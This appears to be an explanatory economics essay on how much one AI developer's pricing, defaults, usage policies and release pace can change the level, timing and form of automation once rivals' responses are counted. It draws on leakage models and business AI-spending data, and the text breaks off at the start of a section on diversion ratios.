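# How far one AI developer's product choices can change automation across the economy

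## What a developer decides and what counts as an automation outcome

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains its own large AI models and sells access to them. Consumers and office workers use the models through apps such as ChatGPT and Claude. Businesses also connect their own software to the models and pay according to how much text the models read and write. Because one model can draft a letter, answer a customer or write a program, a change in what a single developer sells can affect many occupations at once. The effect on the economy is harder to estimate because several companies sell close substitutes and the developer's customers decide who does which work.

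A developer controls five kinds of decision. The first is price. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80 percent. The second is defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them. When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025, the agent by default asked for permission before editing a file. The third is the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the developer's models. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. The fourth is whether to build or release a product. In May 2025, GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, released an agent that takes on a programming task and returns the finished code for review. The fifth is the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's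 chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in model capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

### From a model to jobs and wages

A model affects the labour market in several steps. The developer trains the model and builds a product around it. A firm adopts the product, and its managers and staff reassign tasks between people and the system. The firm's output then changes in quantity, quality or cost, and jobs and wages change in response. The developer controls the first two steps and can influence adoption through price, defaults and rules of use. The later steps depend mostly on the firm and the market it sells in.

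Adoption can lag well behind capability. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that within months AI would write about 90 percent of software code. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that this proved largely true inside Anthropic. But in most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40 percent in January 2026, up from close to zero three years earlier.

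Researchers can also trace most of the chain with data in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub across three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a proposed change. The economists matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately.

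Programmers using all three generations of tools made 180 percent more commits (saved bundles of code changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions for users). The gap was wider for interactive agents alone, with lines of code changed rising by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four.

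Their explanation is that code needs human work before it becomes a product. Someone has to review it, fit it to the rest of the program and decide to ship it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, at 0.25. Any value below 1 means that the two are complements, so that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In their model, if AI multiplies output at one stage by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by the factor

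[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the next one. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26 percent.

In the model, a gain of a given size raises final output more if it enters at a later stage, because fewer human bottlenecks remain ahead of it. The range of tasks a product can do therefore matters, as well as how well it does them. None of the autonomous agents in the study could publish a release, so product design accounts for some of the shortfall at that stage. Better AI models also mattered. Among programmers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Opus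 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and it rose sharply once Opus 4.5 replaced them.

These estimates are observational, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with tools that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, had no lasting rise in commits. Commits rose 23 percent among adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109 percent for interactive AI agents. The timing of adoption is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. The drop between code and releases may differ in size in other industries, and the data exclude software that companies write for internal use.

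The effect on jobs depends on how much of the extra output buyers want. Suppose each worker produces 30 percent more. The firm needs the same number of workers if it also sells 30 percent more, but only about 77 percent of them if its sales stay flat. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei described the choice similarly in May 2026, saying that firms can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

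Evidence about this last step is thinner. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent in just over a year. Such a fall can have several causes, and payroll totals cannot be used to identify which company's product, if any, contributed to it. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) allows that AI could hollow out some jobs, gradually reshape others and create new ones at the same time.

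### Automation and augmentation

Automation is use of AI in which the system does a task that a person would otherwise have done. In augmentation a person still does the task, with the system's help. Demirer and colleagues express the difference in an equation for the effective work, e, that goes into each stage of production:

e = B·h₁ + min(a, φ·h₂)

Here h₁ is the time a person spends producing, h₂ is the time they spend reviewing AI output, and a is the amount of that output. AI augments the person when B is greater than 1, because each hour of human effort then yields more. AI partly automates the stage when φ is greater than 0. The system then produces the work, but the work counts only to the extent that someone has time to check it. As φ grows without limit, the need for review disappears and the stage becomes fully automated.

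Autocomplete augments the writing of code, while an autonomous agent automates the writing and leaves the programmer to review it. The programmer's job changes but still exists, so any figure for "how much work AI has automated" depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. It also depends on how people use the product. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can each work step by step with a programmer or run alone on a larger task, and Demirer and colleagues note that the boundary between augmentation and automation has more to do with supervision than with the technology. Using AI takes money and also human time, for instructions and review, so a developer whose product requires approval at every step by default increases the human time automation takes, even if the listed price stays the same.

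Some economists reserve the word augmentation for something more ambitious than speeding up existing work. Erik Brynjolfsson, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes it as using AI to complement people by enabling them to do new things. The distinction matters for wages. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish technologies that raise the productivity of labour, raise the productivity of capital, automate tasks, level out differences in expertise, or create new tasks. In their scheme, only creating new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because it generates demand for new expertise. A tool that speeds up existing work can leave a firm with too many people if sales stay flat. The economist Joshua Gans objects that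 the three never make clear what pro-worker AI is. This matters in practice because a developer that wanted to favour such products would need some way to recognise one before selling it.

### Level, timing and form

A developer's choice could change the final level of automation, its timing or its form. The final level is the share of work that AI does once firms have finished adjusting to the technology. Timing is how soon automation reaches a given share. Form covers which tasks AI takes over and whether people review its work, keep making the decisions or move to new tasks.

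A hypothetical example shows why level and timing need separate treatment. If the automated share of work was going to rise steadily from 10 to 50 percent over ten years, and a decision delays the whole rise by one year, the share will be 4 percentage points lower for most of the decade. It will still reach 50 percent, one year late. Someone who compares only the final levels would miss that many people kept their work for a year longer and governments had a year longer to prepare.

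The form of automation can differ even when its level and timing are the same. Two insurers might hand the same half of their claims handling to AI in the same month, after which one dismisses its clerks and the other sends them to visit policyholders whose claims are in dispute. An early form may also last, because a firm that has reorganised around a system that works alone has lost the staff and routines that another arrangement would need. Through this effect, which economists call path dependence, a choice about form can eventually change the level of automation.

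Each outcome is a total across the economy. If one lab banned a use and every affected customer took that work to a rival, the lab's sales would fall but total automation would not change.

### Three positions on who or what sets the course

Mechanize is a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and its founders argue that technology determines the course of automation. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) support this with examples from the history of invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other developed irrigation, writing and bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues infer from these cases that inventions arrive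 soon after their prerequisites, regardless of who makes them.

They then discuss the technologies that societies did restrain. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did nearly the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite treaties. They treat human cloning as a real but weak exception, since any advantage from it would take decades to appear, whereas they expect AI to bring large advantages quickly. They also argue that a system that replaces workers will eventually beat one that assists them, because it isn't limited by human time. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms on their own. They expect augmentation to last only in the short run, while AI remains limited, and say that attempts to steer "will only delay the inevitable".

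That leaves timing open, a larger concession than the title suggests. The historical cases are also mostly about when people invent a technology, and reveal less about how widely firms use it or on what terms. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects the determinism outright and argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues measured do not settle the dispute, because they limit the effect of automation today but also give customers a reason to pay for systems that need less review.

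A second group holds that people choose the direction of technology, but its members disagree about who chooses. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) makes a modest case that developers have some influence. In the passage that Kahn quotes, Amodei contrasts "cost savings", where a firm does the same thing with fewer people, with "innovation", where it does more with the same number. Amodei expects the market to produce both in the end and thinks a competitive AI company cannot refuse to serve either. But he suggests that a developer could sometimes nudge its customers towards innovation, which "may buy us some time". This tentative claim concerns the form and timing of automation and leaves its final level to the market. It was also more of an intention than a programme, since in January 2026 Amodei wrote only that Anthropic was "actively thinking about this". Kahn points out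 that the essay doubles as marketing for a company whose customers value caution. Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough and considers binding government measures necessary to some extent.

Acemoglu and colleagues go further, regarding AI's potential as a collaborator as equally transformative and underused. They blame the incentives of firms and developers, path dependence and a widespread ideology in favour of automation. Brynjolfsson also sees excessive incentives to automate among technologists, executives and policymakers, and warns that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them. If they are right, the final level of automation is also undecided. But the remedies Acemoglu and colleagues consider include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and public investment in health care and education, which are tools for governments. A society may be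 able to choose the direction of technology even if no single company can, particularly if incentives across the industry favour a different direction.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise the role of the technology's users. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so progress will depend on whether institutions can make testing faster. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan (2026), in *What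 will be left for us to work on?*, adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

On this view, a lab may change little by holding back its next model while customers are still absorbing the last one, and may change more by making an existing model easier to adopt. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. The software data partly support their view. Releases rose far less than code did, as they would expect, but early users of Claude Code increased their output soon after a stronger model arrived, without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

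## How much restraint survives rivals' responses

When a developer blocks a use of its models, total automation falls only by the part of the work that customers give back to people or drop instead of taking to another supplier. Rival developers may also copy the restriction, which makes the fall larger. A rough formula combines the two effects:

fall in total use ≈ s·x·(1 − d) + (1 − s)·x·m

Here s is the developer's share of all automated use, and x is the fraction of its use that the policy blocks. The diverted share, d, is the fraction of the blocked use that moves to rivals, to tools that customers build themselves, or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The imitation rate, m, is the fraction of rivals' business that becomes subject to the same restriction.

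Suppose a developer has 40 percent of all automated use and blocks a tenth of that, or 4 percent of the total. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of the blocked use moves elsewhere and that rivals with a quarter of the remaining market adopt the same rule. The developer's policy then directly lowers total automated use by only 0.8 percent. Imitation lowers it by a further 1.5 percent, because the imitators have 15 percent of the market and block a tenth of their use.

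Imitation has a larger effect than the developer's own restraint whenever

m > s(1 − d)/(1 − s).

This threshold is about 13 percent in the example. It falls to about 2 percent for a developer with a 10 percent share and the same rate of diversion, so a small developer can hardly change total use except through what its rivals do.

The formula probably overstates the effect of imitation because it leaves out customers who abandon the imitators too. If 80 percent of the imitators' blocked use also moved to unrestricted suppliers, imitation would lower the total by only 0.3 percent, and it would exceed the direct effect only if suppliers with two-thirds of rivals' business imitated the restriction. But each supplier that joins leaves customers with fewer alternatives, which reduces d. Imitation also counts as an effect of the developer's choice only where rivals would not have restricted the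 use anyway.

The diverted share, d, may be low in the first weeks after a restriction and much higher a year later, because customers need time to test another model and connect their software to it.

### How much of a cut rivals replace

A simple model shows how d depends on the number of competitors. In a Cournot market, a standard description of industries with few sellers, each firm chooses how much to supply and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Suppose that n identical firms each pay a cost c to supply one unit, and that the price is a − bQ, where Q is the total supplied. A firm that supplies the quantity q keeps expanding until the profit on one more unit equals the revenue it loses by pushing down the price of the units it already sells:

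a − bQ − c = b·q, so q = (a − c)/b − Q

Each rival therefore raises its own output by exactly as much as total output falls. Now let one firm withhold a unit, and call the resulting fall in total output f. The other n − 1 firms each add f, so

f = 1 − (n − 1)·f, which gives f = 1/n.

If one of four firms holds back one unit, its three rivals each add a quarter of a unit, so a quarter of the restraint remains. With ten firms, only a tenth remains.

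*Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz 2009) reaches the same result for a different problem. When a climate policy covers only some of the firms in an industry, the uncovered firms expand, and economists call the resulting emissions leakage. With linear demand, N uncovered firms replace N/(N + 1) of the output that the covered firms cut. By the same formula, more of a cut survives when rivals join it. If two of four firms hold back, a third of their combined cut survives, and if three do, half survives.

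Ritz finds that leakage exceeds one half even without linear demand, as long as demand meets fairly weak conditions and enough firms remain outside the policy. There are exceptions, such as Ritz's example of a lone rival that responds to the cut by reducing its own output, but economists generally consider such cases unusual.

Differences between products matter more for AI. In Ritz's extension of the model, leakage, the share of a firm's cut that rivals replace, is g·N/(N + 1), where N is the number of rivals and g runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If g is 0.5, three rivals replace 37.5 percent of the cut and 62.5 percent survives. A developer's restraint therefore has the most effect on uses where its model is hardest to replace.

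### When nothing survives, and when nearly everything does

Firms in a Cournot market choose quantities, but AI developers publish prices and serve whoever pays them. If products are identical and rivals have spare capacity, competition keeps the price at cost even after one firm holds back. The blocked customers buy elsewhere at the same price, so total use does not fall. Ritz shows this for markets with at least two unrestrained firms. A single remaining supplier could raise its price, and some customers might then give up the use.

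The result is close to the opposite if rivals have no spare capacity. Farrell and Shapiro (1990), in *Horizontal Mergers*, studied how large firms outside a merger change their output in response to it. Georgiadis, in *Module 5*, a set of lecture notes, works through their method. The notes define a response λ for each rival, which is the amount it adds for every unit by which total output falls. It follows that the retained effect is

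1/(1 + Σλ),

where Σλ is the sum of the rivals' responses. With linear demand and constant costs, each λ equals 1 and the retained effect is again 1/n. If the cost of an extra unit rises with output at a rate r, then λ falls to b/(b + r). When r is three times b, for example, three rivals replace only 43 percent of the cut. If their chips are already fully occupied, r is in effect infinite, λ is zero and the whole cut survives until new chips arrive.

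Even then, the blocked use may continue. A bank that loses access to one model could outbid a smaller customer for capacity on another, and the smaller customer would go without. Total use would fall by the full amount blocked, but the developer would have little control over which use ended.

The effect of restraint also depends on what the firm does with the chips it frees up. If it leaves them idle or uses them for research, the shortage continues. If it leases them to a competitor, that competitor can serve the diverted customers, and total automation doesn't fall. The same may happen if the firm uses the chips for other automated work of its own. To reduce total automation during a shortage, a developer would therefore have to forgo income from its spare capacity as well as from the blocked sales.

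### Changing the product instead of withholding it

When use moves to rivals, the amount of automation that moves with it also depends on how much the rivals' products automate. Ritz similarly multiplies the leakage of output by the relative emissions of the firms that take it over. If those firms emit enough, a partial climate policy raises total emissions.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a developer blocks 100 units of work in which its model did 60 percent and people did the rest. If 80 of those units move to a rival whose agent does 90 percent, AI does 72 units of work, up from 60. The restraint has then increased automation, even though AI is used on 20 fewer units. This can happen whenever the less restrictive products also need less human involvement.

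Ritz's application to the European market for cold-rolled sheet steel, where 12 of the 15 suppliers were in the European Union, suggests an alternative to reducing output. If EU producers could lower emissions only by making less steel, about 75 percent of the reduction would be offset by higher emissions abroad. This leakage is much lower if they can also make each tonne more cleanly, because those reductions do not send buyers to another supplier. But it is still around 25 to 30 percent or higher when the improvement is below 20 percent.

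The AI equivalent of cleaner steel would be a product that customers still want to buy but that leaves more of the work or the decisions to people. How much this reduces leakage depends on how much it adds to customers' costs. In Ritz's model, cleaner production always raises costs, so covered firms always lose some sales. A developer whose product requires more human time should expect to lose some too.

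### Why customers look for a substitute

The more a blocked customer would lose by going without AI, the harder it will look for another supplier. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms in one sector that each choose how many of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm a wage, minus the cost of the AI. But the worker who loses the job spends less, including on the sector's product. Since the firms all sell the same product at the same price, they share the lost revenue equally. The firm that automates therefore keeps the whole saving but bears only its own share of the loss.

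Let v be the saving per task, ℓ the demand that the sector loses per task, N the number of firms and α the fraction of tasks that a firm automates. Easy tasks come first, and the cost of fitting AI into one more task is k·α. A firm acting alone automates until

v − ℓ/N = k·α,

whereas the firms would maximise their joint profit by stopping at v − ℓ = k·α. The gap between the two automation rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, and it widens as the number of competitors grows.

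In an example that uses some of the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of 100, AI does a task for 30, so the saving, v, is 70. Workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages through new jobs or transfers and spend half of their income in the sector, so the spending lost to the sector per automated task, ℓ, is 35. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only 5 of that loss. If k is 100, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if each automated only 35 percent.

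Each firm earns more by automating, whatever the other firms do, which makes automating a dominant strategy in economic terms. Other firms' layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount whether or not it automates, so a firm that holds back loses sales without saving on wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas infer that a voluntary agreement among these firms would not hold, even if all of them understood the problem.

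Customers therefore have a strong reason to get around a developer's restrictions, even if they think their industry is automating too fast. In the example, a blocked customer gives up 65 per task before integration costs. It will switch suppliers if the extra cost of the next-best model, including switching and any loss of quality, is less than the customer's net gain from automating. That gain is large for the easiest tasks, so they will probably move to another supplier. For tasks near the margin, integration costs use up most of the saving, so a slightly worse or more expensive substitute may be enough for customers to have people do them instead.

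Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost demand that falls on other firms. In the example, the tax would be 30. A developer could add 30 to its own price, but its customers could avoid the charge by switching to another supplier, which they could not do with a tax that covered every supplier.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

The conclusion that firms automate too much depends on several assumptions about where the lost wages go. The basic version assumes that the owners of firms spend none of their profits in the sector. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, owners' spending narrows the gap. In a version without integration costs, it offsets the lost demand completely only if owners spend at least ℓ/v of their profits in the sector, which is half in the example. Falling wages also reduce the incentive to automate,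 but they remove the problem only if they fall to the cost of the AI. New firms entering the market do not remove the problem, and can make it worse by dividing the market further.

A deeper objection is that automation moves income from workers to owners rather than destroying it. Owners save a larger share of it, but in an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until other people borrowed and spent the extra savings, so total demand would hold up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this argument but say that the adjustment stalls when rates are already near zero or when workers who lose their jobs cannot borrow against future income. The case for their tax therefore depends partly on economic conditions that have little to do with AI.

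It also depends on how many workers AI displaces and how soon they find comparable jobs. If they recover all their lost wages, the gap is zero, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. The paper cites older research in which displaced workers had large, lasting earnings losses. It also reports that US employers cited AI for roughly 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025. The investment firm a16z, quoted in Fortune, points out that the Stanford economists who found falling employment among young workers also found growth in entry-level roles where AI augments workers. The economist Anton Korinek answers that artificial general intelligence, if the effort to build it succeeds, would not be another Industrial Revolution. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that a crisis is under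 way.

Most of this dispute matters little for the diverted share. If automation destroyed no demand, a firm in the example would gain 70 instead of 65 from automating each task, so it would try slightly harder to find a substitute. Even if critics of the demand argument are right that there is no case for a tax, one developer's restraint would be no more effective.

The size of the saving matters much more. The model assumes that AI completely replaces the person doing a task. But Demirer and colleagues found that AI-written code still needs a great deal of human work, which suggests that the saving is often smaller than the wage. Customers who save little have less reason to replace a product that a developer withdraws. As models improve and need less checking, customers save more and have more reason to find another supplier.

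### Leakage from cuts in oil supply

Oil producers face a similar problem if they cut output to protect the climate, since other producers can sell more. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) estimated the effect for Norway, which produced about 2 percent of the world's oil. Norway had not made such cuts, so the economists simulated them using estimates of how strongly buyers and other producers respond to the oil price.

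In the study's main case, other producers replace about 55 percent of the oil that Norway leaves in the ground. The higher oil price also leads some buyers to switch to coal and gas. When emissions from extraction are also counted, the net fall in global emissions equals 35 percent of the carbon in the oil that Norway withholds.

That is far more than the Cournot model with identical firms would suggest. A producer with 2 percent of such a market would be one of 50, and only 2 percent of its cut would survive. The difference arises because other oil producers have to turn to costlier fields to expand. In a competitive market where a small producer cuts output, the price rises until extra supply and reduced demand together fill the gap, so the fraction that survives is approximately

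e_D/(e_D + e_S),

where e_D and e_S measure how strongly demand and other producers' supply respond to a given percentage change in price. Fæhn and colleagues set both at 0.5, based on a review of earlier estimates, which is why about half of the cut in oil survives. The producer's market share determines how large a cut it can make but hardly affects the fraction that others replace.

The estimates are sensitive to these responses. If supply responds twice as strongly as demand, the net reduction in emissions drops from 35 to 20 percent of the amount withheld. If demand responds twice as strongly as supply, the reduction rises to 53 percent. If OPEC, the exporters' cartel, adjusts its output to keep the price constant, the reduction is only 0.5 percent. Price competition with spare capacity has almost the same outcome, because in both cases buyers don't face a higher price and have no reason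 to use less.

During a shortage of chips, AI may resemble the oil market, since rivals can expand only at rising cost. Over several years, the supply of AI is likely to be more responsive than the supply of oil because manufacturers can make more chips and developers can find ways to serve more customers with each one. If rivals' supply responded to price five times as strongly as demand, only about 17 percent of one developer's cut would remain after rivals responded. A rival can also build an equivalent of a product that a developer withholds, whereas no other country can pump the oil that Norway leaves under its own seabed.

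Other differences favour the AI developer. Oil buyers can switch suppliers easily because crude is much the same whoever sells it, but a company that has built its software around one model may have to rewrite and retest it before using another. Buyers who turn from oil to coal also undo some of the climate benefit, whereas a company that turns from AI to its own staff automates less, which is the purpose of the restraint. Open-weight models are closer to coal, because a customer can run them without any developer's continuing permission.

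Fæhn and colleagues cite work by the economist Bård Harstad showing that a group of countries could prevent leakage from supply cuts altogether by buying the oil deposits that foreign producers would otherwise tap next and leaving them unused. They add that such purchases could fail in practice because of poor information, incomplete contracts and failed bargaining. An AI developer would find this remedy hard to copy, because buying spare chips and leaving them idle would raise the price of chips and give manufacturers a reason to produce more.

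## Market shares and how readily customers switch

Applying the formula for restraint to a real company requires the developer's share of all automated use, s, and the fraction of blocked use that would move elsewhere, d. Market data give a fair idea of s, though it varies depending on whether one counts paying firms, money, consumer users or tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers meter the use of their models. The evidence on d is much weaker, because researchers have rarely followed customers who lost access to a model.

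### How large is one developer?

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, tracks AI spending by more than 85,000 American businesses on its platform. Its AI Index counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

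Many businesses appear in more than one of these figures. Only 56.8 percent of the sample paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent of the sample, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's lead is wider in spending and tokens, which Ramp measures for the smaller group of customers that use its token-tracking software. *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, gives a similar figure for business spending on APIs, the connections through which a firm's own software uses a model. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the two largest developers rank in the same order in Ramp's billing data.

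| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | 6.3% |
| Money spent on tokens, week ending October 23 (Ramp) | 60.5% | 35.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Tokens processed, same week (Ramp) | 59.8% | 37.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | – |

Ramp's data probably understate Google's share. Many businesses get Gemini models as part of an office software package and never pay for them separately, as Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) explains.

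Shares of spending can also change quickly without many customers leaving. Four weeks before the week in the table, Anthropic had 51.3 percent of token spending and OpenAI 44.2 percent. Over those four weeks, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42 percent and that of Anthropic's by 16 percent, which reduced OpenAI's share of spending. OpenAI's share of tokens fell by only 3 points, and because the total number of tokens grew by 37 percent, it was processing about a quarter more of them than before. Kharazian's monthly totals show spending in October growing slightly faster at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so a single week's share is only a rough guide.

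Token counts come closest to measuring how much work AI does, but they are still a poor measure of s. A coding agent that rereads a large program at every step uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a customer, and a token count does not show whether a person worked on the task alongside the system. A reasonable estimate of Anthropic's share of American businesses' spending on direct access to models is 55 to 60 percent. Its share of all automated use must be lower, because that total includes AI built into other software, models that firms run themselves and most use outside the United States.

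It also includes consumers, whom none of these sources cover. OpenAI trails Anthropic in Ramp's data but has a far more widely used consumer app. If a restriction applied only to consumer apps, business spending would be a poor measure of its reach.

### Whose spending the figures describe

Ramp says that its customers are larger and faster-growing than the average American firm and more inclined to adopt new technology, although software start-ups make up less than a tenth of them. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's adoption rate of 55.9 percent in September with a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, in which 19.8 percent of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The gap partly reflects differences in date and definition, because the Census figure is from early May and measures use, while Ramp's measures payment. Ramp's data also leave out free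 tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026), so its figures are too low.

Kharazian finds that 1 percent of the businesses in the sample supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from it. Most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in this group spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with about $16 for the median firm that pays for AI.

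The spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service teams accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. A developer with 60 percent of token spending may therefore have great influence over how companies write software but very little over how they handle invoices or schedule staff. For most occupations, the relevant s is the developer's share of AI use in that kind of work, which none of these sources report.

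The concentration also affects d. If a developer blocked a use that mattered to its largest customers, a few thousand technically skilled firms would largely determine how much use moved to rivals. These firms can test and connect a new model more easily than a dentist's office can, and they have far more money at stake. They also adjust their spending quickly. Fortune reported that the top 1 percent of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August 2026, and by October Ramp's figure for the group had risen above its August level.

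### American firms and Chinese open-weight models

A customer that loses access to one developer can turn to an open-weight model, and many of the best of these come from China. Estimates of how many American firms already use them vary widely by source. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, received payments from only 0.3 percent of Ramp's businesses in September 2026. But a firm can run DeepSeek's models on its own computers or pay an American hosting company for access, and neither would count as a payment to DeepSeek. *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*, from the newsletter The AI Corner, reports that 6.1 percent of AI-using businesses use platforms offering open-source and Chinese models, though some of them presumably use other models on those platforms.

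Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models, which it calls open-source, account for 19 percent of business usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending. If both shares refer to the same market, a token from an open model costs on average less than a fifth as much as a token from a closed one.

The Chinese share looks much larger on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, reports that in July 2026 the top five models there by token volume were all Chinese for the first time. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare and change models, and a ranking by tokens favours cheap models that people use in bulk. The ranking is therefore a better guide to what price-conscious programmers do than to what American companies do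 in general, although Minevich calls OpenRouter the closest thing the industry has to a television rating.

Firms can also save money by moving work to a cheaper model from the same supplier. Fortune reported that the most advanced models' share of usage among Ramp's customers fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. Some of that work probably stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell cheaper models. The fall shows that many customers will accept a less capable model for part of their work. If a developer blocked that part, these customers would have more substitutes than customers who need the strongest model.

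### A market whose leaders keep changing

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed academic evidence on how customers choose between models. It uses daily token counts, prices and response speeds for the models on OpenRouter, with continuous data from January 2025. It also uses records of which models each business customer used on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter covers nearly every model that programmers can reach through an API, but its users are disproportionately young firms, and about half of their recent use was for programming. Azure's customers are probably more established, but in that period they had fewer models to choose from and mostly used OpenAI's.

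Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. If these changes happened because customers readily abandon one developer for another, d would be close to 1. But total tokens were growing fast, so a developer could also lose share without losing any use. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, released in August 2025, won a very large share within a week, helped by subsidised prices and partnerships with coding apps. Anthropic's and Google's shares dropped, yet use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues conclude that the new model expanded the market.

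Customers do not treat models with similar test scores as equivalent. Open-source models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score on a standard set of benchmarks, yet closed models handled most of the tokens. The paper's introduction puts the open models' share consistently below 30 percent, but its detailed results show about 25 percent in January and December 2025 and a peak of 45 percent in August. Customers may be paying for quality that benchmarks miss, or they may distrust open models because of privacy, brand or lack of support. Either way, many who lost access to a closed model would probably try another closed model before an open one.

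The number of good substitutes also varies by task. The average programming token on OpenRouter came from a model with a benchmark score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation, so programmers choose from a shorter list of acceptable models. Programming was also as concentrated as a market with two or three developers of equal size. In the Cournot model, between a third and a half of one developer's cut would remain after its rivals responded. That estimate is too high because, as the success of Grok Code Fast 1 shows, a rival with almost no share of a use may still be able to serve it within days.

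Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* relies only on OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on turnover, open-source prices and differences between models, but omits the earlier paper's results on price sensitivity and on firms that use several models. The omitted results are also harder to apply to d.

### Why new Claude models mostly replaced old ones

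Economists measure switching with a diversion ratio. If one product loses 100 units of sales because its price rises or it becomes unavailable, and a competing product gains 30 of them, the diversion ratio from the first to the second is 0.3. Adding up the ratios for every alternative the developer doesn't offer gives d.

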